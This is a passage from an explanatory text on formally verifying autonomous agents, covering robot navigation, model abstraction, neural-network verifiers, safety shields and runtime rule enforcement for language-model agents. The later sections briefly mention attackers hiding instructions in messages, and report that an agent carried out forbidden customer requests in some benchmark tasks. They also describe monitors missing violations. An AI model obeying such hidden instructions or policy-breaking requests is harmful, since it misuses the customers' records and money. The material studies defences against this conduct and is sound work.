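All six involve the third constraint, on texture and lighting. The derivation shows that Polly uses this constraint only to separate obstacles from floor, so a designer who wants to use the robot on a patterned carpet can replace the texture detector with, for example, a colour detector and keep the rest. A downward staircase at Brown would have tested the second constraint, since a floor with a staircase is not flat. Polly might have detected the edge and stopped, but Horswill chose not to risk testing it.

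Some failures are more serious than others. Horswill found that when Polly failed, it usually detected obstacles that weren't there and stopped unnecessarily. That is a failure to make progress, whereas driving into an unseen wall is a failure of safety. A designer can often reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. When Horswill made the robot less sensitive to dark areas, it no longer veered away from the dark stretch of corridor, but it also failed to stop for dark obstacles there.

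He eventually solved the problems on the seventh floor by changing the environment instead of the robot. Closing the office doors kept out the sunlight, and an obstacle placed opposite the dark stretch stopped the robot from veering.

Some of Polly's assumptions were more fragile than the one about the carpet. The robot recognised the kitchen by comparing what it saw with a stored image. In ten trials, it succeeded every time when travelling east and eight times when travelling west. But after someone moved the water bottles in the doorway, it could not recognise the kitchen from the east at all (Horswill 1993, *Polly*).

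The proofs assume that the constraints hold, and whether they do in a particular building is an empirical question. Horswill calls the constraints "partial theories of the environment" and argues that designers should test them like other theories. He did most of the derivations after the robot was working, because he rarely understood an environment well enough beforehand to know which constraints were worth using.

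### Describing the environment more coarsely

When the designer simplifies the model but not the environment, a proof about the simple model also holds for the detailed one for many properties, provided that the simple model is an over-approximation. An over-approximation allows everything the detailed model can do, and possibly more.

The usual way to build an over-approximation is to merge states. A function *h* maps each detailed state *s* to a simple state *h*(*s*). The simple model has a step from *a* to *b* whenever some detailed state merged into *a* has a step to some detailed state merged into *b*. A simple state is a starting state if any detailed state merged into it is a starting state.

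For any trace *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … of the detailed model, *h*(*s*₀), *h*(*s*₁), *h*(*s*₂), … is by construction a trace of the simple model. So if all traces of the simple model have a property, all traces of the detailed model have it too. The property must depend only on facts that the simple model keeps, such as whether the robot is in the stairwell.

Simplifying the environment can save a lot of work. With 20 offices, the delivery robot has 19 billion states, mostly because they record which offices have parcels waiting. If the designer drops those facts, 18,480 states remain. In the simple model, the robot may pick up a parcel for any office whenever it is in the mail room, even if nobody has sent one. The simple model therefore includes every trace the real robot can produce, along with many it can't. None of these traces leads to the stairwell, so the real robot is safe too.

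A model that describes a road as "road, other cars and things to avoid" supports a safety proof if it is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen on the real road. If a thing to avoid can move in any way that a child, a dog or a falling crate could, the model covers all three. But if the model assumes that every other car stays on its own side of the road, the proof doesn't cover a car that crosses the line.

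Even a correct over-approximation doesn't preserve every kind of claim. Its extra traces can't hide a violation, but they can make something look possible when it isn't. For example, the simple model may show that the robot can deliver a parcel to office 7 because it has a trace in which that happens, but in the real building there may never be a parcel for office 7.

Chaki, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Automated, Compositional and Iterative Deadlock Detection* that freedom from deadlock may not carry over either. For example, being in office B is a dead end once the door has shut and locked for good. If the designer merges this state with "in office B with the door open", the merged state has a step back to the mail room, so a checker that looks for states with no way out will find none. The designer can avoid this by first marking the dead ends in the detailed model and keeping the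 marks in the simple one, because avoiding marked states is a safety property and carries over. Chaki and colleagues instead use an algorithm with abstractions designed to detect deadlock.

Liveness properties do carry over if the designer can prove them in the simple model, but often that is impossible. Suppose the corridor from the mail room to office A is ten metres long and the robot moves one metre per step. In a detailed model with one state for each metre, the distance left is a ranking function, so the robot arrives. If the designer merges all the positions between the two rooms into a single state called "corridor", the step from the third metre to the fourth becomes a step from "corridor" to itself. The simple model therefore has a trace in which the robot stays in the corridor forever.

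The designer can fix this by adding a fairness assumption to the simple model, namely that the robot doesn't stay in the corridor for ever. The designer can prove this assumption from the distances in the detailed model, so unlike the assumption about the door, it doesn't require trusting the environment.

### Refining the model after a false alarm

If a simple model is too coarse, a model checker may report a counterexample that the detailed system can't produce. Suppose the designer keeps only the robot's location, which leaves four states. The simple model then merges the robot's ordinary visits to office A with an unreachable state in which the robot is at office A with a parcel for A and steps into the stairwell, so the checker reports the trace "mail room, office A, stairwell".

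Choosing what to merge is usually manual work that takes considerable creativity and insight, as Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues remark in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. Their method, which they first described in a 2000 report, *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automates the choice by using false counterexamples to decide which details to put back:

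1. Build a coarse model automatically from the structure of the program.
2. Check the property. If it holds in the coarse model, it holds in the detailed one, and the work is finished.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, try to follow it in the detailed model, keeping track of every detailed state the system could be in after each step.
4. If the detailed system can follow it to the end, the violation is real.
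5. If it gets stuck, split the merged state where this happened, so that the same false counterexample can't occur again, and return to step 2.

In the example, the robot in the detailed model can follow the trace from the mail room to office A, but it hands over its parcel as it arrives, so its next step is back to the mail room. The method splits "office A" into "office A with a parcel for A" and "office A without one". No step leads into the first state, so the stairwell is now unreachable, and a model with five states is enough to prove safety. The split uses the same fact as the invariant in the original safety proof, but the program found it without the designer's help.

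If the detailed model is finite, the process must end, because each round splits at least one state of the simplified model and there are only finitely many detailed states to separate. In the worst case, it rebuilds the whole detailed model and saves nothing. If the detailed model has infinitely many states, the process may never end.

The method suits properties that must hold on all traces. Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, also presents an alternative for claims about what a system is able to do. Its model distinguishes steps that the detailed system may be able to take from steps that it definitely can. The checker returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and refines the model only if the result is "unknown". The models are more complicated, but Grumberg concludes that the extra power is worth the effort.

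### Verifying decisions instead of outcomes

Refinement requires a sufficiently detailed model of the environment, and nobody has one for a robot searching a collapsed building. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore propose proving properties of the agent's decisions and dealing with the effects of those decisions separately. They aim to show that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad.

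The approach requires a particular design. Ordinary control systems handle continuous tasks such as steering, while a separate program makes the high-level decisions. This program keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, its goals and its intentions, which are the goals it is actively pursuing. Writing B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends", Fisher and colleagues express the central requirement as

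B(*φ* → ◇*bad*) → □¬I*φ*.

If the agent believes that achieving *φ* will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends to achieve *φ*.

To check such requirements, they first work out what information the program can receive. A model checker then runs the program with every possible combination of these inputs. This is a very coarse over-approximation of the environment, since it allows a sensor to report a survivor at one moment and nothing at the next. But the checker doesn't need a model of rubble or weather. It also runs the actual decision-making program, so there is no separate model of the program that could be wrong.

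In the rescue example, Fisher and colleagues proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, because its sensors might miss someone under the rubble. To reach a conclusion about actual survivors, the designer also has to assume that the sensors detect them accurately. It then follows that the robot either finds someone or is searching an area that really is empty. If the sensors turn out to be less reliable than assumed, engineers must withdraw this conclusion, but the proof about the program still stands.

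Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that this separation makes assumptions about the world easier to see. In a single large model of agent and environment, even the modellers may overlook such assumptions.

The method can find real mistakes. For example, nobody can prove that a satellite will never leave its set path, because a broken fuel line could push it off. The researchers tried to prove that it would always eventually get back, assuming that its equipment worked. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs. In one, the satellite was repairing a thruster and planning its return when it received an order to move somewhere else, and it ended up trying to go to both places at once.

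Another example is an unmanned aircraft that has to follow the UK's Rules of the Air. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is a danger of collision. Fisher and colleagues proved that whenever the program believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. Unlike the theorem about ACAS X, this result involves no speeds or distances, so it does not show whether the turn will prevent a collision.

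They defend the approach partly by comparing programs with people. Safety analyses of aircraft usually assume that a competent pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can check whether a program will do so. After an accident, they can also tell whether the agent was misinformed or knew of the danger and went ahead.

An agent can meet the central requirement through ignorance, which is a weakness in the comparison. If the delivery robot's program cannot represent the stairwell, the robot never believes that stepping left will make it fall. The requirement therefore never forbids that step, and the robot can fall without violating the requirement. Dennis and colleagues also give a stricter version, □B¬*bad*, which requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no beliefs about the stairs would fail this version, but it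 would still allow an agent that wrongly believed it was safe. With either version, the designer needs separate evidence that the agent forms accurate beliefs about the relevant dangers.

Fisher and colleagues leave probability for future work. Almost any action by a rescue robot could end badly, so a useful requirement would be that the agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives. They also say little about agents that learn or make new plans. Their method works only if the program's beliefs and intentions are written down where a checker can read them. They note that a neural network can also act autonomously, but its reasons for acting are often opaque.

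## What can be proved when the agent is a neural network?

The safety proof for the delivery robot relied on a rule in its program that the robot hands over a parcel as it arrives in office A. Suppose the designer replaces the program with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the robot tries actions, usually in a simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that rewarded actions become more likely.

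The result is a long formula. Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (weights), adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even a small network can have thousands of weights, and they contain no readable rule such as "hand over the parcel on arrival", so a designer who inspects every weight may still not know where to start looking for an invariant.

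There are three main ways around this. A designer can calculate bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs, train a certificate together with the network and then check it, or leave the network unverified and use a shield to block its dangerous actions.

### Bounding the outputs

Suppose the robot is rolling towards the stairs, and a network turns its distance *x* from the edge, in metres, into a speed in metres per second. The network has two hidden neurons:

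h₁ = ReLU(*x*)
h₂ = ReLU(*x* − 1)
speed = h₁ − h₂

The designer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 when *x* is between 0 and 2. There are infinitely many distances to try, but interval arithmetic can deal with them together by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers:

| Range of *x* | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
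| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The speed equals the distance up to one metre and stays at 1 beyond that, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The bounds in the first row are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The upper bound of 2 combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, but no single distance produces both.

Splitting the region helps because the values of *x* assumed for the two neurons can't differ as much within a small piece. The range from 0 to 1 needs no further splitting. If the designer cuts the range from 1 to 2 into five pieces, each 0.2 wide, the upper bound is 1.2 in every piece, which completes the proof.

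This takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷². Better tools also keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between 1 and 2, h₁ is *x* and h₂ is *x* − 1, so *x* cancels out and the speed is exactly 1. If a neuron's sum could be either positive or negative, the tool can split the problem into those two cases instead of splitting the inputs, but the number of cases can double with each such neuron. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

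### What verifiers can handle

In 2017, Guy Katz and co-workers introduced Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and applied it to 45 networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 neurons, five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar constants). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition still uses these networks but now allows each tool just under two minutes per problem.

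The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as one of the aircraft networks.

A network's size is a poor guide to how much a verifier can prove about it, though. Some properties for the largest network let only one pixel vary. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible.

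Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier takes one image and tries to prove that no small change to its pixels would alter the classification. Such a proof doesn't show that the classification is correct, or anything about other images. One network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

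Other problems are closer to what an agent's designer wants to know. In one set, a network estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last, and the verifier must show that the estimate stays within an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports a proof, they may notice only if another tool finds a counterexample. They want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter less who or what wrote the verifier. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, largely wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

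### From the network to the loop

Bounding a network's outputs requires a region of inputs but no model of the environment. The bounds alone don't show whether the robot falls down the stairs, because the same network with the same speed bounds can be safe or unsafe depending on how often it chooses a new speed. Suppose it chooses one every *T* seconds, so that the next distance is *x* − *T* × speed. If *T* is half a second, the robot never reaches the edge, because once it is within a metre it covers only half the remaining distance each time. If *T* is two seconds, a robot one metre from the edge travels two metres before its next decision and falls.

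To verify the whole loop, a tool bounds the network's outputs, uses the equations of motion to bound the possible next states, and repeats this for each decision. Any looseness in these bounds accumulates. If *T* is half a second and the robot starts between one and two metres from the edge, it is between 0.25 metres and one metre away after two decisions, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 2.5 metres. This range includes positions beyond the edge, so the tool can't prove that the robot is safe.

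Loops are therefore much harder to verify than networks alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 control tasks. None of the networks had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. In one task, a car with a network as its cruise control follows another car that suddenly slows down. All four tools proved, each in at most four seconds, that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

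A drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. It had to reach a certain height and stay close to it, again within a period of five seconds. One tool proved that it would in 33 seconds. Another split the starting region into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, and a third succeeded only when it shrank the starting region to a hundredth of its width in each direction. No tool solved a spacecraft docking task in full, although simulations suggested that the controller was safe.

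How the designer trains a network can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For the task of steering a robot round an obstacle, the tool CORA took almost seven minutes to verify a network trained in the usual way, but only about two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust.

A task based on the aircraft system ACAS X shows how much the result depends on the model of the environment. Nine small networks advise a pilot, and the tool has to prove that the aircraft stays more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for the next ten seconds. In one case, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending at 22.5 feet per second. Sasaki and colleagues report that the property holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations the model allows, but fails if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer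 to the intruder.

### Training a certificate with the controller

The results from the ARCH competition cover a limited time, usually a few seconds. Certificates such as invariants and ranking functions can cover an unlimited time. If the environment includes random disturbances, the designer can use a certificate that guarantees a minimum probability that the agent stays safe or reaches its goal.

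Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced one called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function *V* that gives each state a number and meets four conditions, where *p* is a probability below one:

- *V*(*s*) ≥ 0 in every state.
- *V*(*s*) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- *V*(*s*) ≥ 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
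- There is a fixed ε > 0 such that, in every state outside the target where *V*(*s*) ≤ 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of *V* after the next step is at most *V*(*s*) − ε.

If such a function exists, the agent reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least *p*.

The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt and makes only bets that are fair or worse. The chance that this gambler ever has £10 is at most one in ten, since with a higher chance, a gambler who stopped at £10 would end up with more than £1 on average. Likewise, if *p* is 0.9, *V* starts at 1 or less and must rise to at least 10 before the agent can enter an unsafe state, so the probability of that happening is at most 10%. The agent also can't wander forever, because *V* falls by at least ε per step on average and can't become negative. The certificate therefore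 serves as both a barrier certificate and a ranking function.

Suppose the delivery robot is in office A and has to get to office B, and someone has propped the door open. Each step to the right succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise a faulty wheel takes the robot one place to the left. The designer could use these values:

| Place | *V* | Expected *V* after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Stairwell (unsafe) | 8 | – |
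| Office A (start) | 1 | 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9125 |
| Mail room | 0.125 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Office B (target) | 0 | – |

The expected value decreases in both places where it must. For *p* = 0.87, 1/(1 − *p*) is about 7.7, which is less than 8, so the robot has at least an 87% probability of reaching office B without falling. The exact probability is 89%.

For a network that controls continuous motion, nobody can write down *V* by hand. Žikelić and colleagues make *V* a second network and train it together with the controller. A separate program then checks the conditions over a grid of states. At each grid point, it requires *V* to fall by a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. The program returns any state that violates a condition to the training process, and the cycle repeats. As with an invariant suggested by a language model, unreliable training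 doesn't invalidate the proof, provided that the check is sound.

They tried the method on three small tasks, with a limit of three hours each. The highest probabilities they could prove in these runs were 93.3% for a simple system with two state variables, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles. In another test, they started from controllers with only a little training. They found no valid certificate for any task when they kept these controllers fixed and trained only the certificate. When they trained both networks, they could guarantee 96.7% for the first task and 80.9% for avoiding obstacles, but they still found no valid certificate for the pendulum.

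Safety-critical systems often need much higher probabilities. A guarantee of 99.9999% requires *V* to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a function that steep needs an extremely fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to represent the logarithm of *V*, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this change and tighter estimates of how steep the networks are, they prove guarantees as high as 99.9999%.

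*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates for systems that move in continuous time. It reports that existing controllers, especially deep networks, often can't guarantee a high probability of success, and that designers then retrain them repeatedly with little idea of what to improve.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a function that may serve as a certificate. This value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a suitable reward, a constant minus the value function is a certificate for requirements of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". Strong fairness has this form, and sets of such requirements can express any formula in temporal logic. The theorem assumes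 that the controller already meets the requirement with probability one and, in one version, that the expected time until it next makes progress has an upper limit. A designer would therefore treat a learned value function as a candidate and check it. Abate and colleagues have so far tested this only on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly.

All these certificates depend on a detailed model of the environment, including the equations of motion and the probability of each disturbance. If the delivery robot's wheel actually fails one time in five, the probability of reaching office B is only 76%, and the proof of 87% no longer applies. Sometimes the model is itself a trained network. In one VNN-COMP problem, a small network that approximates a drone's motion replaces the equations, and the verifier checks a stability certificate for the drone. Verifiers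 can handle the network more easily than the equations, but the result applies to the approximation, so the designer needs a separate argument to extend it to the drone.

### Shielding an unverified network

A shield checks each of the agent's actions against a model of its consequences and blocks any that could lead to a violation, so the designer doesn't have to prove anything about the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment.

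It isn't enough to block actions that immediately cause harm, because by then it may be too late to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it gets there. The shield therefore has to know the full set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. One way to compute this set is as follows:

1. Start with all the states in which nothing bad has happened.
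2. Remove every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the environment could respond in a way that leads outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

Suppose the delivery robot is too heavy to stop at once. In each step it can raise or lower its speed by one metre per step, or keep it the same, up to a maximum of three. It then moves that distance towards the stairs, and it falls if it goes past the edge. If the robot is two metres from the edge at speed three and slows to two, it reaches the edge still moving at speed two. Even if it slows again, it moves another metre and falls. The first round of the calculation removes the state at the edge with speed two, and the second removes the state two metres away with speed three. The finished calculation shows that the robot needs at least one metre at speed two and three metres at speed three.

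The shield allows an action only if every possible result is in the remaining set. When the robot is four metres away with a speed of two, speeding up would leave it one metre away with a speed of three, so the shield blocks that action. It allows the robot to slow down or keep its speed, and the network can choose between them. If a slippery floor could make the robot slide an extra metre whenever it moves, the robot needs five metres instead of three when its speed is three.

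Alshiekh and colleagues describe putting a shield either before the network, where it lists the safe actions the network can choose from, or after it, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it's unsafe. Either way, the guarantee holds however badly the network behaves, including during training, when an agent is most likely to try something dangerous. The amount of computation needed to build the shield doesn't depend on the network's size.

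The model must be an over-approximation of the environment, but it can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. For the stairs, the shield needs the robot's distance and speed but nothing about parcels. Such a model can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states. But if it is too coarse, the shield will block safe actions.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) extends shields to environments whose workings the designer doesn't know in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with chance by letting the designer choose how much risk to accept. This helps the robot with the faulty wheel, because any attempt to leave office A could take it into the stairwell, and a shield that tolerated no risk would never let it leave. The paper's software generates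 the model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. A designer can't generate a model of a real building this way.

### Shields for liveness

A safety shield would allow the delivery robot to stand still forever. The shield can't enforce a liveness property by blocking actions, because no single action violates such a property.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields for every requirement that temporal logic can express, including liveness. The shields work with networks that give each action a probability. They use strategy templates, the sets of local rules described earlier for robots that share a building with people.

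A small change in the probabilities can be enough to satisfy such rules. Suppose a network has learned to serve only office A, and a shield ensures that on each visit to the mail room the robot picks up a waiting parcel for B with probability at least 1%. The chance that it ignores B on 500 visits in a row is then less than 0.7%, and the chance that it does so forever is zero. The robot still mostly does what the network learned to do. *Follow the STARs* shows that the loss in expected reward can be made as small as the designer likes if the agent can move between any two states from which it can still meet the requirement. Weaker intervention makes office B wait longer, so the shield can adjust how strongly it intervenes while the robot is running.

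A research group at MPI-SWS is extending its work on these methods to agents driven by language models, according to its project page, *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*.

A liveness shield needs more from its model than a safety shield does. If the model includes an outcome that can't happen, a safety shield at worst blocks actions that are safe. For a liveness shield, the model must also show which actions lead towards the goal, and it may have to include favourable assumptions about the environment, for example that the door to office B keeps opening.

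## What can be proved about agents built on language models?

An agent's language model may have tens of billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can handle. Requirements such as "don't give one customer's refund to another" are also hard to express as bounds on a network's outputs. Most designers therefore prove properties of the software around the model rather than of the model itself.

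Consider an agent that deals with customers of an online shop. Its language model only reads and writes text. Ordinary software does everything else, in a loop:

1. The software sends the language model its instructions, a list of tools (such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund") and the conversation so far.
2. The language model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details the tool needs.
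3. The software delivers the message or runs the tool, adds the customer's reply or the tool's output to the conversation, and goes back to the first step.

The language model can change the shop's records only through a tool call, which the software can refuse to carry out. The usual method is to model the software as a state machine and assume that the language model may write anything. *AgentVerify* (2026), which presents one such framework, calls the language model a "non-deterministic oracle" inside the machine. This assumption is an over-approximation, much like running a decision-making program with every possible combination of sensor readings. A proof based on it covers every language model, even one following instructions an attacker has hidden in a message.

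Suppose the shop's rule is "no refund before an identity check". For a single conversation, the state has to record two facts: whether a check has succeeded and whether the agent has issued a refund. The language model may output a refund request in any state, but the software runs the refund tool only if a check has succeeded, and no step erases the record of that check. "If there has been a refund, there has been a successful check" is therefore an invariant. The designer still has to find every route to a refund. If cancelling an order also returns the customer's money, the software has to apply the same condition to the cancellation tool.

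The same assumption makes it almost impossible to prove that the agent gets anything done. A language model that may write anything may keep apologising and never issue a refund, so "a customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is false in the formal model. The designer could limit each conversation to 30 turns and then hand unfinished cases to staff. The number of turns left falls with each turn, so it is a ranking function and every conversation ends, provided that each turn does. But every conversation would also end if the agent handed every case to staff.

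### Thirty properties for a system of agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies the method to systems in which several agents work together. In its example, a user asks a financial planner to "create a budget and invest $1,000". One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment.

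They describe such a system with two models. The host-agent model covers the agent that talks to the user. This agent works out what the user wants, looks up the available agents and tools in a registry, and has a language model divide the job into sub-tasks. The plan is a graph that shows which sub-tasks have to wait for others. The host agent hands out the sub-tasks and combines the results. The task-lifecycle model follows one sub-task from creation, through waiting, readiness, dispatch and execution, to completion. If a sub-task fails, the host agent may retry it or try a fallback. A sub-task can also end up cancelled or in permanent error.

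Allegrini and his co-authors wrote 16 properties for the first model and 14 for the second:

| Kind | Host agent | Task lifecycle | One of the formulas, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every user request eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | The host agent uses an outside agent or tool only if it has passed validation |
| Completeness | 1 | – | Every request eventually leads to a clarification or a plan |
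| Fairness | 2 | – | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
| Reachability | 2 | – | There is a trace in which the host agent replies to the user |
| Transition constraints | – | 3 | A failed sub-task with no fallback is next retried, cancelled or marked as a permanent error |

In symbols, the first is AG(*request* → AF *response*). AG means "in every state of every trace", and AF means "eventually, on every trace from this state".

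Some of the formulas are weaker than their labels suggest. Allegrini and colleagues define completeness as finding a solution whenever one exists, but a host agent whose plans never work would satisfy the formula. Their two fairness properties concern outside services, which the host agent doesn't control, and they call this an assumption. The formula closest to the delivery robot's fairness requirement is listed under liveness and requires the host agent, once there is a plan, to eventually start every sub-task in it.

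The properties also conflict if a sub-task fails permanently. Suppose the financial planner can't get any market data, and the host agent marks that sub-task as a permanent error. One safety property allows the host agent to start a sub-task only when everything that sub-task depends on is complete, so the risk calculation never starts. Another allows the host agent to respond to the user only after it has started every sub-task, so it can never respond, even to report the failure. This violates the first liveness property. The host agent could avoid this by making a new plan without the failed step, but the formulas don't require it to. A model checker given a model with permanent failures would return this trace as a counterexample.

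Allegrini and colleagues use a case study to argue that particular properties would counter particular attacks, but they did not verify a running system. For example, the validation rule is meant to keep out malicious tools, but they assume that the module that does the validating works correctly. They leave deriving models from real code and checking them for violations to future work.

### Checking each tool call before it runs

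Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules on a real agent while it is running. The designer writes the rules in a small language with five basic forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | If the agent calls tool P, it has already called tool Q |
| After | If the agent calls P, it calls Q later |
| Forall | Every call to P meets a condition |
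| Exists | At least one call to P meets a condition |
| Seq | The agent calls P and later calls Q |

A rule can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to facts in the shop's records. For example, the agent may look up an order only if the order exists and an earlier customer lookup by email address found the person who placed it.

Agent-C applies the rules as follows:

1. The language model writes a tool call, and Agent-C checks that each detail is of the right type, such as a number or a piece of text.
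2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who placed the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and asks a solver whether any continuation of this trace satisfies all the rules.
4. If one does, the software runs the tool. If none does, or the solver can't decide within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call and the language model tries again.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation, so that the language model can take account of it in its next attempt.

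The third step is Alpern and Schneider's test for a violation of safety, so Agent-C can enforce the safety part of a rule but not the liveness part. For example, Agent-C never blocks a call because of the rule "after opening a file, the agent closes it" by itself, since the agent could still close the file later. If the language model ends the session with the file open, Agent-C labels the run as having ended in error. Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, and that every run that ends without the error label satisfies the rules. They assume that no other program changes the records in the meantime.

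Like a shield, Agent-C blocks actions without examining the network that chose them, but unlike a shield, it doesn't need a model of how the environment will respond. This is enough for a shop's agent, which can nearly always stay safe by declining to act, but it would not be enough for the car heading for a cliff.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. They used 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, with another language model playing the customer. The table shows how often the agents kept to the policy, and how often they completed the task while keeping to it:

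| Language model and tasks | Kept to policy, without → with Agent-C | Completed within policy, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
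| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 tasks for each setting in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in five of the 17 shop tasks. With Agent-C, no agent did so in any task.

The theorem predicts the figures of 100%, so they mainly confirm that the program works as designed. The last column is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have stopped the agents from finishing. Part of the improvement may come from how success is defined, though. A task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure, so an agent can raise its score just by doing the same work in the permitted order. Agent-C also slowed the agents, raising the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

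### Checking logs and workflows

*AgentVerify* presents a framework with 23 templates for rules such as "a high-risk tool call needs a person's approval first" and "the agent never deletes something and then sends an email". The paper describes the framework as a model checker but tests it on recorded traces, so the results show only whether it detects violations in past runs.

The tests used 15 invented scenarios. Checking the complete log afterwards was 86.67% accurate. A simpler method, which checked conditions before and after each action separately, was 80% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Monitoring the agent as it ran was only 6.67% accurate. The monitor missed all six violations that people had labelled catastrophic, because each unfolded over more steps than it tracked. The log check found all six, but only after the agent had finished. Agent-C keeps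 the whole trace, so it avoids the monitor's limit on steps.

Tools can also check some agents before they run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes AgentProof, a 2026 tool that extracts a graph of an agent's possible steps from code written in four popular frameworks. When its developers applied it to 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% of them, and 55% failed a rule about when a person has to approve an action. It can check a graph with 5,000 nodes in under a second. AgentProof comes closer than Allegrini and colleagues' work to verifying real software, but the designer has to fix the graph in advance, and many agents plan as they go.

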